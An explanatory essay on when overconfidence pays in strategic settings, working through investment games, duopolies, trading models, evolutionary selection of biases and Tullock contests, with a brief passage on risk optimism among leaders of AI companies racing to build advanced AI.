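# The strategic value of overconfidence in contests and races

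## What overconfidence is and how a false belief can pay

Overconfidence is a belief about one's own ability, rank, information or prospects that is more favourable, or more certain, than the facts warrant. Psychologists mostly treat it as a harmful error. Moore and Healy note in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that researchers have used it to explain wars, strikes, litigation, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. Economists and evolutionary theorists have asked whether the error can also be useful. A competitor who overrates himself may do better than one who judges himself accurately, because rivals yield to him or because other people trust him. Whether and when this happens matters for any contest among a few players who watch each other, including the race among companies to build advanced AI.

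### Overestimation, overplacement, overprecision and risk optimism

Overconfidence can mean three separate mistakes. Overestimation means rating one's own performance, ability or chance of success too highly. A student who thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right, when she got three, has overestimated her score. In his blog post *Overconfident about overconfidence*, Collins gives the example of professional golfers, who typically believe they sink about 75 per cent of their six-foot putts but actually sink closer to 55 per cent.

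Overplacement means ranking oneself too high among other people, like a student who guesses that she came top of the class when half the class beat her. The standard example is driving. According to Collins, 93 per cent of American drivers rate themselves better than average. They could all be right, since a few terrible drivers can pull the average below almost everyone else, but as Moore and Healy point out, most people cannot be better than the median.

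Overprecision means being too sure that one is right. In a typical test, people estimate a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, by giving a range that they are 90 per cent certain contains the answer. These ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

These mistakes do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores while believing that they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy can explain this without assuming vanity. People know little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially when they guess about others. Someone who expected 5 out of 10 on a quiz that proved very hard, and who got 2, might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the rest of the class. If the others also got 2, she has overestimated her score and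 underplaced herself. Similarly, an inventor attempting something very difficult could easily be too hopeful about the project and too impressed by the competition. A person who makes one of these mistakes in one field may not make it in another. Li (2024) compared people's baseball forecasts, matrix puzzles and guesses at weights, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable across the tasks; overprecision might be, depending on how it is measured.

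Risk optimism is something else: putting the probability of a bad outcome, such as a catastrophe, below what the evidence supports. It is a mistake about the world, and it can sit alongside a perfectly sound view of oneself. A mountain guide may be exactly as good as he thinks he is, and the best in the valley, and still be wrong about whether the slope above him will avalanche. The head of a company can likewise be right about his engineers and wrong about the dangers of what they are building. (Overprecision, for its part, goes with gloom as easily as with cheer. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of disaster on thin evidence is overprecise and no risk optimist.)

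The literature does not always separate overconfidence from risk optimism. Overestimation, as Moore and Healy define it, includes overrating one's chance of success, which comes close to risk optimism where success means getting through without an accident. But Johnson and Fowler's *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) lists a feeling of invulnerability to risk separately from an inflated view of one's own qualities. Heifetz and Spiegel's *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions* (2001) uses the word "optimism" throughout, but a footnote limits it to beliefs about the effect of one's own actions and excludes beliefs about the state of nature. A proof that this kind of optimism is advantageous therefore doesn't show that playing down a danger is. We also can't assume that people play down dangers by default, since Moore and Healy cite evidence that people overestimate low-probability risks,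 such as the risk of dying in the coming year.

### True payoffs, expected payoffs and commitment

A player's true payoff is what the player gets on average given the actual facts, and the expected payoff is what the player thinks he will get on average. The two are equal for someone with accurate beliefs but differ for an overconfident person, who chooses based on the expected payoff and receives the true one. A false belief cannot help a person who acts alone and has the willpower to carry out whatever he judges best in the long run. It can help someone who tends to put off worthwhile work, and it can help when other people react to the player.

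Heifetz and Spiegel give a simple example in which two players each decide how much to invest. Player i earns (α − b·xⱼ − xᵢ)·xᵢ, where xᵢ is the player's own investment, xⱼ is the rival's, α is the basic return and b measures how much the rival's investment hurts player i. Suppose α is 15 and b is 1, the strongest rivalry they consider. A player's best reply is the investment that earns the most given what the rival invests, which here is (15 − xⱼ)/2. If the rival invests 5, the best reply is also 5. When both invest 5, each earns 25 and neither can gain by changing their investment alone, so this is an equilibrium. The more one player invests, the lower the other's best reply, which makes their investments strategic substitutes.

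Now suppose that one player wrongly believes the basic return is 18, and the other knows he believes this. The optimist wants to invest more whatever his rival invests. The accurate player anticipates this and invests less, so in the new equilibrium the optimist invests 7 and the accurate player invests 4. The optimist expects to earn 49 but actually earns 28, which is still more than the 25 he would have earned with accurate beliefs. His rival earns 16.

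In that result, the overconfident player does better both in relative payoff, which compares him with his rival (28 against 16), and in absolute payoff, which compares him with what he would have earned with accurate beliefs (28 against 25). An absolute gain is harder to achieve. A player who believes the return to be 24 invests 11, drives his rival's investment down to 2, and earns 22 to the rival's 4, but he would have earned 25 with accurate beliefs. Studies that show only that overconfident people do better than others therefore don't rule out that overconfidence made them worse off. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, found that an overconfident trader can gain in both senses. If both players in the investment example believe the return to be 18, each invests 6 and earns 18, so they are both worse off than two realists, although neither would gain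 by becoming the only realist.

The optimist's belief works as a commitment device because it binds him to a course of action and so changes what his rival does. An accurate player could announce that he will invest 7, but he would have no reason to follow through. *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2005) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work and divides the effects of a bias into a direct one, through the player's own actions, and an indirect one, through everyone else's. The direct effect of a small bias is tiny because a slight error near the best choice barely lowers his payoff. In the example, a player who believes the return to be 16 loses only 0.25 if the rival stays at 5, and gains about 1.4 if the rival adjusts. This is why *What to maximize if you must* (2007), by the same three researchers, could show that in almost every game some degree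 of distortion benefits the player who has it.

A false belief that helps a player can also be pessimistic. Heifetz and Spiegel find that moderate pessimism does better when a player's boldness makes the rival bolder too and the rival's boldness harms the player.

### Four ways a false belief can pay

A false belief can benefit its holder by committing them to more aggressive action than an accurate person would take, even when nobody else knows about the belief. Johnson and Fowler model two individuals who want the same resource. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, the stronger wins, and both are harmed by the fight. Because each misjudges the other's strength to some extent, individuals who judge their own strength accurately sometimes walk away from a resource they would have won, and strong but cautious ones sometimes leave a resource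 to a weaker rival who claims it. Overconfident individuals benefit in both situations because they make the claim. Opponents in this model never observe anyone's level of confidence, so the benefit comes from their existing caution rather than from intimidation.

Deterrence is different because the belief itself makes the rival retreat, so the rival has to know about it. In the investment example, if the rival can't tell that he faces an optimist and still invests 5, the optimist invests 6.5 and earns 22.75, less than he would have earned with accurate beliefs. Heifetz and Spiegel suggest that body language might reveal the belief, or that the players might adapt to each other's behaviour over several rounds without ever learning what the other thinks. Some optimism is still advantageous if rivals recognise the optimist only sometimes, but the less often they do, the smaller the amount that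 helps. The rival doesn't have to share or respect the belief. Each player in the model thinks his own estimate is sound and the other's is biased, but the rival still backs off because he expects the optimist to invest 7.

Overconfidence can usefully increase effort even without an audience. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, consider a person who must decide whether to work now for a later benefit and who gives too much weight to the present. Suppose the effort is equivalent to a loss of 3, success brings a gain of 10, and the person values future gains at only 60 per cent when it is time to start. Looking ahead, the project is worth doing if the chance of success is above 30 per cent, but when the time comes, the person will start only if the chance seems higher than 50 per cent. Somebody whose real chance is 40 per cent will therefore give up on a worthwhile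 project unless he overestimates his chance, for example at 55 per cent. If his real chance were 20 per cent, the same belief would lead him to take on a project that leaves him worse off on average. The benefit also depends on ability and effort reinforcing each other. Where only passing counts and talent can replace work, a high opinion of oneself encourages "coasting", and slight pessimism is more useful.

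Finally, a false belief can make its holder more persuasive to people who are deciding whom to hire, follow or fund. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Someone who believes the claim shows no signs of lying, avoids the mental effort of maintaining a lie, and may be punished less if the truth comes out. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, found in a laboratory that people with higher private confidence seemed more able in face-to-face interviews, even after controlling for how confident they said they were. Persuasion therefore works only if the audience notices the confidence but doesn't notice that it is unfounded. Deterrence doesn't need the second condition, so persuasion is more fragile over time. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist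 quoted as a critic of the theory in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, believes that overconfidence may backfire in the long run.

### Sincere belief and strategic projection

Self-deception means coming to hold a false belief because holding it is useful. Strategic projection means stating a belief one does not hold, or overstating one that one does, because doing so is advantageous. An observer who hears only the statement can't tell them apart. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that several earlier experiments on confidence in front of an audience mostly recorded what participants said in public, not what they privately thought, so the results could reflect either one. Theorists sometimes treat the two as separate traits. For example, in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) let self-deception and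 bluffing spread side by side in one population.

Pretended and real overconfidence lead to different choices. In the investment example, an accurate player could pretend to believe that the return is 18. If the rival is fooled and cuts back to 4, the pretender's best reply is 5.5, not the 7 a true believer would invest. This earns him 30.25, more than the true believer gets. But a rival who understands this won't cut back to 4, and if he sees through the pretence entirely, both invest 5. A true believer is credible because he really will invest 7, even though 5.5 would earn him more against a rival who invests 4.

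So a belief deters others only if its holder acts on it. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, require both that the holder keep acting on the biased belief and that others respond to the resulting behaviour. They mention things that might keep a person committed to a belief, such as avoiding sources that would correct it, following an ideology, or having a narcissistic or naive personality. Acemoglu and Yildiz (2001), in *Evolution of Perceptions and Play*, question the assumption that people act on their beliefs. Once people have misperceptions, those who don't act on them may do better than those who do, so we shouldn't expect evolution to have made everyone act on what they believe.

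The difference between projecting confidence and believing in it shows up when bad news arrives. Someone who is only projecting keeps an accurate estimate in private and can quietly hedge, sell, slow down or get out while still sounding cheerful, whereas a believer may carry on. Heifetz and Spiegel's optimists stay optimistic by dismissing a fixed share of their bad results as flukes, and Heller and Winter suggest that learning can strengthen a bias that serves its holder, although unambiguous evidence should still correct it. Better information might therefore change the believer's conduct but would do little for the projector, who already has it. A penalty for false statements would worry the projector but mean little to someone who thinks he is telling the truth. Acts that carry a risk for the speaker, such as holding on to shares he could sell, are also better evidence of belief than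 speeches. A person can start out projecting and end up convinced, and Scientific American reports a dispute over whether "self-deception" is the right name for beliefs that drift in a convenient direction.

### How the question arises for AI companies

Catastrophe risk is the probability that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. A leader who believes this probability is low has less reason to slow down, and claiming it is low helps him appeal to investors and recruits, whether or not he believes it. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms the winner and the loser alike. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two rival states, both race when the fear of being overtaken outweighs the fear of catastrophe, so a mistaken sense of safety could by itself keep a race going. A low estimate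 need not be mistaken or insincere, since, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on false beliefs, in which the leading actors recognise the catastrophic risks but competitive pressure keeps them going.

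## Models of firms and traders: overconfidence as a commitment

In the investment game, one player happened to be an optimist, but a firm's owner can choose who runs the firm. Economists use models of a duopoly, a market with two sellers, to study whether an owner would choose an overconfident manager on purpose.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price equals 100 minus their total output. Each firm chooses its output without seeing the other's. If firm A produces a and firm B produces b, A earns (100 − a − b) × a. For any given b, A earns nothing if it produces either zero or 100 − b, because the price falls to zero at 100 − b. Its profit peaks halfway between these outputs, so A's best reply is (100 − b)/2. By the same reasoning, B's is (100 − a)/2. Both firms are making their best reply only when each produces 33.3, which gives a price of 33.3 and a profit of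 1,111 each.

Now A's owner hires a manager who believes that the price will be 125 minus total output, and B's manager knows he believes this. A's manager thinks his best reply is (125 − b)/2, while B's is still (100 − a)/2. Putting the second formula into the first gives a = 37.5 + a/4, so A produces 50 and B produces 25. The true price is 25, and A earns 1,250 while B earns 625. A's manager expected a price of 50 and a profit of 2,500, both twice the true figures, but his owner earns 139 more than with an accurate manager.

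A bigger mistake would help less. If the manager overrates demand by t, A produces (100 + 2t)/3, and B's output and the price both equal (100 − t)/3. A's true profit is (100 + 2t)(100 − t)/9, which rises until t reaches 25, falls back to 1,111 at t = 50, and keeps falling after that. At t = 25, the false belief leads A to produce exactly what an accurate firm would produce if it could commit to its output before B chose. As in the investment game, B has to know about the false belief. If B still produces 33.3, A produces 45.8 and earns only 955.

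Now suppose both owners can choose how much their managers overrate demand, t for A's and u for B's. A's true profit is then (100 + 2t − u)(100 − t − u)/9. The first bracket grows by 2 for each unit of t and the second shrinks by 1, so the profit peaks where 2(100 − t − u) = 100 + 2t − u, which gives t = (100 − u)/4. By the same reasoning, B's owner chooses u = (100 − t)/4. Both conditions hold only when t and u are 20. Each firm then produces 40, the price is 20, and each earns 800.

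| Demand as A's manager sees it | Demand as B's manager sees it | Outputs (A, B) | Price | True profits (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111, 1,111 |
| 125 | 100 | 50, 25 | 25 | 1,250, 625 |
| 120 | 100 | 46.7, 26.7 | 26.7 | 1,244, 711 |
| 120 | 120 | 40, 40 | 20 | 800, 800 |

An owner earns more by hiring the manager who sees 120, whether the rival is accurate (1,244 against 1,111) or biased (800 against 711). But when both owners hire such a manager, each earns 800, less than the 1,111 each would earn if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off when they all make it. Buyers gain when both owners hire such managers, because the price falls from 33.3 to 20.

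### Two informed traders

Kyle and Wang found the same structure in a model of a financial market, where two traders have private information about an asset's value. Each wants to buy before the price reflects that information, but both traders' buying pushes the price up. The overconfident trader overestimates how precise his information is, so he trades more heavily on it, whether buying or selling. His rival expects this and trades less. Like the players in the investment game, each trader knows what the other believes and thinks him wrong, which is the "agreement to disagree" in the paper's title.

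A simplified version shows how overconfidence can raise a trader's true profit. Suppose that both traders get the same news, that a correct reading of it values a share at 100 pence above today's price, and that every thousand shares they buy raises the price by a penny. If they buy x thousand and y thousand shares, each makes 100 − x − y pence per share, the same formula as in the duopoly. Two accurate traders buy about 33,300 shares each and make £11,111 each. If one trader trusts the news too much and values a share at 125 pence above today's price, he buys 50,000. His rival cuts back to 25,000, and the overconfident trader makes £12,500. In Kyle and Wang's full model, too, an overconfident trader can earn more than his rival and more than he would if he were accurate.

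They then let two funds choose their managers, and for some parameter values the choice is a prisoner's dilemma in which both hire overconfident ones. In the stripped-down version, this happens when overconfident managers overrate the news by less than 33.3 pence, because a fund then does better with one whatever the other fund does. Between 33.3 and 50, a fund wants an overconfident manager only if the other fund doesn't have one. With an error of 40, for example, he earns 1,200 against an accurate rival (in the units of the table), but against another overconfident manager he earns 311, while an accurate manager would earn 400. So one fund hires an overconfident manager and the other doesn't. Above 50, neither fund wants one.

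The hiring argument also assumes that the other fund can recognise an overconfident manager, and that the manager is trying to make money for his own fund. A manager whose bonus grows with the risks he takes may trade too much without benefiting the fund.

Overconfidence doesn't always make the rival retreat. *On the Impacts of Overconfidence under Information Diversity* (Zhou and Zhen, 2021) builds on Kyle and Wang's framework but gives the two groups of traders information about different things. When one group trades more aggressively, the market can become more liquid, meaning a given order moves the price less. The other group can then trade more aggressively too, and ends up better off.

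In the later model of Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang's *Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* (2018), all traders are equally overconfident, so nobody has an edge. Their false beliefs sustain trade. In a large market, trade happens only if each trader believes his own signal is at least slightly more than twice as accurate as anyone else's, and with three traders the ratio must exceed four. With less disagreement, each trader would want to hold back more than the others do, and trade would stop.

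### Hired managers and competition on price

The two duopolists above chose quantities, but many firms set prices. The difference could matter a great deal, because a firm produces less when its rival produces more, but usually cuts its price when its rival does. Englmaier and Reisinger (2014), in *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment*, found that owners hire aggressive managers whether firms compete on quantity or price. Pires and Santos-Pinto (2020), in *Overconfidence and Timing of Entry*, describe the model as one in which two firms sell differentiated products and their managers may be accurate, pessimistic or optimistic about the size of the market. The managers see each other's type before they compete.

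When firms compete on price, one manager's overconfidence can raise both firms' profits. Suppose that each firm has no costs and sells 100 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. A firm's best reply to a rival's price r is 50 + r/4, so two firms with accurate beliefs both charge 66.7 and earn 4,444. If A's manager believes that the 100 is 110, A charges 72 and B raises its price to 68. A then sells 62 units and earns 4,464, while B sells 68 units and earns 4,624.

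So the optimism still raises the firm's profit, but only slightly, and the rival gains more. If both owners choose their managers' biases, each picks a manager who overrates demand by 9.1, and each firm earns 4,628. That is more than they would earn with accurate managers, because customers pay higher prices. Pires and Santos-Pinto summarise Englmaier and Reisinger's result as a commitment to aggressive behaviour that raises output and lowers prices and industry profit. That fits competition in quantities, whereas in this example a manager who overrates demand commits himself to charging more.

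The effect of overconfidence also depends on its kind. Pires and Santos-Pinto note that a manager can overestimate his sales or underestimate his costs. The two mistakes have the same effect when firms compete on quantity, but opposite effects when they compete on price. If each unit costs 10 in the example above, accurate firms charge 73.3 and earn 4,011 each. If A's manager thinks that the cost is zero, he charges 68 and B lowers its price to 72. A then earns 3,944, which is more than B's 3,844 but less than A would have earned with an accurate manager.

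Englmaier and Reisinger contrast their result with the older literature on strategic delegation, in which owners gain by handing decisions to someone whose aims differ from their own. Owners in that literature typically tie the manager's pay to sales as well as profit, so he ignores part of the cost of each unit. He therefore behaves like a manager who underestimates his costs, and an owner who competes on price does better without him.

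Delegation can also leave all the firms better off. In *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers*, Englmaier (2010) finds that every firm in a research tournament hires an overoptimist, which can let the firms escape the rat race. The best degree of overoptimism depends on how risky the tournament is.

### Moving first

In all these models, the firms act at the same time and the overconfident one behaves as if it had moved first. Pires and Santos-Pinto instead let the firms choose when to move. The price is again a fixed number, say 100, minus total output. Each firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be zero or some higher amount, say 20, and only that firm observes it. One manager is rational. The other is overconfident, so when his cost is high, he believes it is low with some probability, say 20 per cent. Each firm can commit to an output at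 date 1, or wait until date 2 and see what its rival has done.

In the equilibrium they study, a manager who thinks his cost is low commits at date 1 and a manager who thinks it is high waits. The rational manager therefore commits early half the time, and the overconfident one 60 per cent of the time. When the overconfident manager mistakes a high cost for a low one, he makes what Pires and Santos-Pinto call a leadership gain, because the rational firm produces less in response. He also suffers an overproduction loss, because he produces too much for a firm with high costs. With the numbers above, the formulas give him an average true profit of 907, against 878 if both managers were rational, and his rival gets 808. If the high cost is 40 instead of 20, the loss outweighs the gain, and he earns 791, against 796 if both were rational.

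Overconfidence can raise or lower the combined welfare of buyers and firms. When the high cost is 20, buyers gain about 35 from the extra output and the overconfident firm gains 29, but the rational firm loses 69, so the total falls slightly. When the high cost is 12, the total rises slightly. Both changes are tiny compared with the gains and losses of the individual parties.

This equilibrium exists only if the cost difference is intermediate and the overconfident manager's chance of misreading a high cost is no more than roughly 63 to 69 per cent, depending on that difference. Above this limit, the rational firm expects its rival to commit early almost every time, so it prefers to wait even when its own cost is low. The game also has equilibria in which one firm always leads, whatever its costs, which Pires and Santos-Pinto set aside but do not rule out. If both managers were overconfident,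 they would probably both commit early to large outputs, which would lower industry profit.

### Whether biased players survive selection

In the models so far, owners choose the biases. Heifetz and colleagues instead asked which biases spread when nobody chooses them. In their model, a large population of players with different biases meet in random pairs. Types with higher true payoffs become more common, either because others imitate them or because successful players take part in a larger share of the deals.

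Suppose managers in the quantity duopoly misjudge demand by anywhere from 25 too low to 50 too high. The best error against a rival with error u is (100 − u)/4, so the best error against any of these rivals lies between 12.5 and 31.25. A manager outside that range earns less than one at its nearer edge, whichever rival he meets, so his type becomes rarer. Accurate managers, whose error is 0, are among the first to disappear. Once only errors between 12.5 and 31.25 remain, the range of best errors narrows to between 17.2 and 21.9, then to between 19.5 and 20.7, and so on until everyone overestimates demand by 20, the same bias that two owners would have chosen.

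Heifetz and colleagues give a general formula for the surviving bias, b²α/(4 + 2b − b²), with α and b as in the investment game. Their proof covers values of b below 1, and the bias of 20 is the limit as b approaches 1. When b is one half, the surviving bias is about 5. When b is zero, the players don't affect each other and only accurate ones survive.

Whether optimism or pessimism helps a player depends on the product of three signs: whether a higher action by the rival helps or harms the player, whether the rival responds to a higher action by raising or lowering its own, and whether optimism raises or lowers the player's action. Optimism helps if the product is positive, and pessimism helps if it is negative. When firms compete on quantity, a rival's output harms the firm, and the rival produces less when the firm produces more. These two negative signs cancel, so overestimating demand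 helps. When firms compete on price, a rival's higher price helps the firm, and the rival raises its price when the firm does, so overestimating demand helps again. Underestimating costs, however, leads the firm to lower its price, which makes the third sign negative, so this form of optimism hurts the firm.

*What to maximize if you must* finds that in almost every game a player gains from some distortion, which may be altruism or spite as well as optimism. The exceptions are games where the rival's reaction to a slight bias happens to make no difference to the player, and a game drawn at random would essentially never be one of them. So a population can't settle on perfect accuracy, and in almost every game an owner could gain by hiring someone whose aims differ from the owner's.

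The theorem doesn't show which bias will win, or that the winning bias will be large. It applies to choices of degree, such as an output or a price, whereas a slight bias may not change a decision to enter a market or stay out. It also assumes that players respond to each other's actual beliefs.

### What rivals can see

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, examined that assumption. In their model, people with all sorts of preferences meet in pairs and see each other's preferences always, never, or with some probability in between. If they never see them, a stable outcome has to be an equilibrium of the true payoffs. In the duopoly, both firms therefore go back to producing 33.3, because an optimist whom rivals can't recognise overproduces without making them produce less.

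The case for overconfidence has a different problem when players can see each other's preferences perfectly. Dekel and colleagues find that any stable outcome must then be efficient, meaning that the players' combined payoff is as high as possible. Two efficient duopolists would produce 25 each, charge 50 and earn 1,250 each, whereas two optimists produce more and earn less. The result covers games with a finite number of possible moves, so it doesn't apply directly to the duopoly. But it suggests that optimists win partly because Heifetz and colleagues let players differ only in their optimism. If players could have any preferences, those who cooperate with their own kind might do better.

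Dekel and colleagues report that most of their conclusions hold when players can observe each other's preferences almost perfectly or almost not at all. The exception is that an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when preferences are unobservable may become unstable with any amount of visibility. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, traced this to the kind of signal. In Dekel and colleagues' model, the signal is rare but reveals the opponent's preferences completely. If the signal instead carries almost no information, the equilibrium stays stable no matter how often players receive it. Occasionally learning a rival's real beliefs can therefore matter more than constantly receiving vague signals about them.

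In reply, Heifetz and colleagues return to the quantity game and let each player see the other's bias with a random error of limited size. Accurate beliefs still do not take over, and if the starting biases lie within a bounded range, the population ends up with the same bias as under perfect visibility. A similar result holds when players can send signals about their type and exaggerating is costly. This is only a partial answer. Games with imperfect information usually have many equilibria, so there is no general theorem and the evidence comes from one example. The limit on the error also matters, since with unlimited error a rival could never be sure he was facing a biased player. Heifetz and colleagues accept that accuracy is stable when beliefs are completely invisible.

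The duopoly also supports Heifetz and Spiegel's suggestion that rivals can adapt to each other over several rounds without seeing each other's beliefs. Suppose that both duopolists start at 33.3 and that each then responds to the other's previous output, with A's manager believing that demand is 125. In the first round A produces 45.8 while B stays at 33.3, and A earns 955. In the second round B drops to 27.1 and A earns 1,241. The outputs move towards 50 and 25, although B's manager observes only A's output.

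### Whether markets eliminate biased traders

An older view holds that overconfidence should not last. Heifetz and colleagues cite Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953), who argued that competition drives out firms that don't maximise profit, even if no firm deliberately tries to maximise it. The economist Alvaro Sandroni has similarly shown that when market participants differ in the accuracy of their beliefs, the market eventually drives out the inaccurate ones.

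In one betting example, two people repeatedly bet on a fair coin, and each splits all his money between heads and tails according to the probabilities he believes. One correctly believes the chances are equal, and the other thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance. Relative to the accurate bettor's wealth, the other's grows by a fifth with each head and shrinks by a fifth with each tail. If they start with equal wealth, he has about 13 per cent as much as the accurate bettor after 50 heads and 50 tails. His beliefs don't affect what the other bettor does, so his mistake only loses him money.

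In the duopoly, the optimist's mistake changes what its rival does, and selection by profit removes the accurate firm, which earns 625 or 711, less than the optimist. But optimism has this advantage only in comparisons within the industry. If each firm also had to cover fixed costs of 900, two accurate firms would survive, while two optimists would earn 800 each before those costs and fail.

Overconfident traders might survive even without influencing their rivals. Hirshleifer and Luo, in *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market*, argue that they exploit mispricing better than rational traders do. This mispricing is caused by noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to an asset's value. A cautious trader who spots an underpriced share buys only a little, because the price might move against him. An overconfident one buys more and on average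 makes more. He also takes more risk than he realises, so his higher profit doesn't show that he is better off by his own standards.

The dispute is still open. *Overconfidence and Market Performance* contrasts Alchian's view with that of Kyle and Wang, among others, and tests the question in a laboratory market. Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, question whether selection has to work by bankrupting people. In the standard argument, prices end up reflecting only the beliefs of the most accurate participant. If participants also learn from prices, even naively, taking part makes them more accurate, and prices can keep reflecting the beliefs of many. Such learning could erode an overconfident trader's advantage while he is still solvent. It would not do so in the 2018 model by Kyle and colleagues, where traders correctly infer from the price what others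 think and still trust their own signals more.

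## Models of contests, tournaments and patent races

An optimist in the duopoly gains because his rival produces less in response. When competitors seek a single prize, the rival may maintain or increase his effort, and some false beliefs make the person who holds them try less. Economists usually study such competition with the Tullock contest, in which each player's chance of winning equals that player's share of total effort. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives drug research, election campaigns and Bitcoin mining as examples.

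### Overrating oneself and overrating the prize

Suppose A and B compete for a prize of 100, and neither gets back what he spends. If A spends a and B spends b, A wins with probability a/(a + b) and nets 100a/(a + b) − a on average. One more unit of spending raises A's expected winnings by 100b/(a + b)², so he should keep spending until this equals 1, which happens when (a + b)² = 100b. B's condition is (a + b)² = 100a. Both conditions hold only when each player spends 25. Each then wins half the time and nets 25 on average.

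Now suppose A believes that his own effort counts double, and B knows he believes this. A thinks his chance of winning is 2a/(2a + b), so his condition becomes (2a + b)² = 200b, while B's stays the same. Let a = kb. B's condition then gives b = 100k/(1 + k)², and A's gives b = 200/(1 + 2k)². Setting these equal gives 4k³ + 2k² − 3k − 2 = 0, so k is about 0.916. A therefore spends 22.8 and B 25.0. A expects to win 65 per cent of the time but actually wins 48 per cent.

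A spends less because he thinks he is well ahead. If both spent 25, he would think he had a two-thirds chance of winning and that spending another unit would raise his expected winnings by only 0.89.

If A instead judges his own ability correctly but thinks the prize is worth 200, his condition is (a + b)² = 200b. Combined with B's condition, this gives a = 2b and then 9b² = 200b, so A spends 44.4 and B spends 22.2. A wins 67 per cent of the time. He expects a net payoff of 88.9, but his true expected payoff is 22.2 and B's is 11.1. A earns twice as much as B, but less than he would have earned with accurate beliefs.

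| A's belief | B's belief | Spending (A, B) | A's chance of winning | True payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | accurate | 25, 25 | 50% | 25, 25 |
| own effort counts double | accurate | 22.8, 25.0 | 48% | 24.95, 27.25 |
| prize is worth 200 | accurate | 44.4, 22.2 | 67% | 22.2, 11.1 |
| own effort counts double | own effort counts double | 22.2, 22.2 | 50% | 27.8, 27.8 |
| prize is worth 200 | prize is worth 200 | 50, 50 | 50% | 0, 0 |

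When both players overrate themselves, they put in less effort and each ends up better off than if both were realists. If they both overrate the prize instead, their combined spending equals its full value.

Underestimating the cost of effort has the same effect as overrating the prize. A player who thinks effort costs half as much as it does behaves as if the prize were twice as big. Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests*, gave their overconfident player this kind of bias. He spends more, his unbiased rival spends less, and total spending rises, which benefits the contest organiser. In the example above, total spending rises from 50 to 66.7.

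Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, model overconfidence as a player overrating the effect of his own effort. They argue that political leaders, entrepreneurs and managers typically understand the stakes and the effort required but judge their own prospects too favourably. This seems convincing for a contest over a contract with a known price, but less so for a new market, where the size of the prize is a guess. An earlier version of the paper (2024) proves that with two otherwise equal players, the more overconfident one exerts less effort and is more likely to lose, and that both exert less effort as either becomes more overconfident.

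### Why an equal rival leaves nothing to gain

In the table, A never nets more than 25 against an accurate rival, and this holds for any false belief. B's condition, (a + b)² = 100a, means that A's expected winnings, 100a/(a + b), equal a + b. Subtracting A's own spending leaves b, so A's true payoff equals B's spending. B's best reply to a is 10√a − a, which is never more than 25 and reaches 25 only when A also spends 25.

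Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proves that in a broad class of contests between two equal players, committing to a particular effort doesn't raise a player's payoff, although it does with more than two players. In the duopoly, B cut output whenever A raised it, but here a small change in A's effort around the equilibrium between two realists has almost no effect on B's best reply. The equal two-player contest is therefore one of the rare exceptions to the rule that some distortion almost always benefits a player.

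Ludwig and colleagues found that moderate overconfidence can help a player in both absolute and relative terms. In a two-player contest, it can't raise the overconfident player's true payoff if the players are equal, but it can if that player already has an edge.

### Favourites and underdogs

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, studied a contest between two unequal players in which one can commit to an effort before the other chooses. If the favourite commits first, he chooses more effort than he would if both chose at once. If the underdog commits first, he chooses less.

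Suppose A's effort really does count double. His chance of winning is then 2a/(2a + b). His best spending satisfies (2a + b)² = 200b, and B's satisfies (2a + b)² = 200a, so each spends 22.2. A wins two-thirds of the time and nets 44.4 on average, while B nets 11.1. If A can commit first, he does best to spend 50. B's first unit of spending would then bring in no more than it costs, so B spends nothing and A nets 50.

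If B can commit first, he does best to spend only 12.5. A then spends 18.75, less than before. B wins only a quarter of the time but nets 12.5, and A's payoff rises to 56.25. The underdog's restraint benefits both players because A no longer has to work so hard to stay ahead.

A false belief about the prize can do the work of these commitments.

| Biased player's belief | Spending (favourite, underdog) | Favourite's chance | True payoffs (favourite, underdog) |
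|---|---|---|---|
| neither player is biased | 22.2, 22.2 | 67% | 44.4, 11.1 |
| favourite thinks the prize is worth 200 | 32, 16 | 80% | 48, 4 |
| underdog thinks the prize is worth 200 | 25, 50 | 50% | 25, 0 |
| underdog thinks the prize is worth 50 | 16, 8 | 80% | 64, 12 |

The favourite gains by overrating the prize, while the underdog gains by underrating it. An underdog who overrates it wins more often, so he looks successful judged by victories alone, but he spends all his expected winnings and reduces the favourite's payoff by nearly half.

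The favourite's gain from overconfidence depends on how much he overestimates the prize as well as on his lead. If his effort counts only one and a half times as much as his rival's, he nets 36 with accurate beliefs. His net payoff peaks at 37.5 when he thinks the prize is worth 200, and it falls below 36 when he thinks the prize is worth more than 600.

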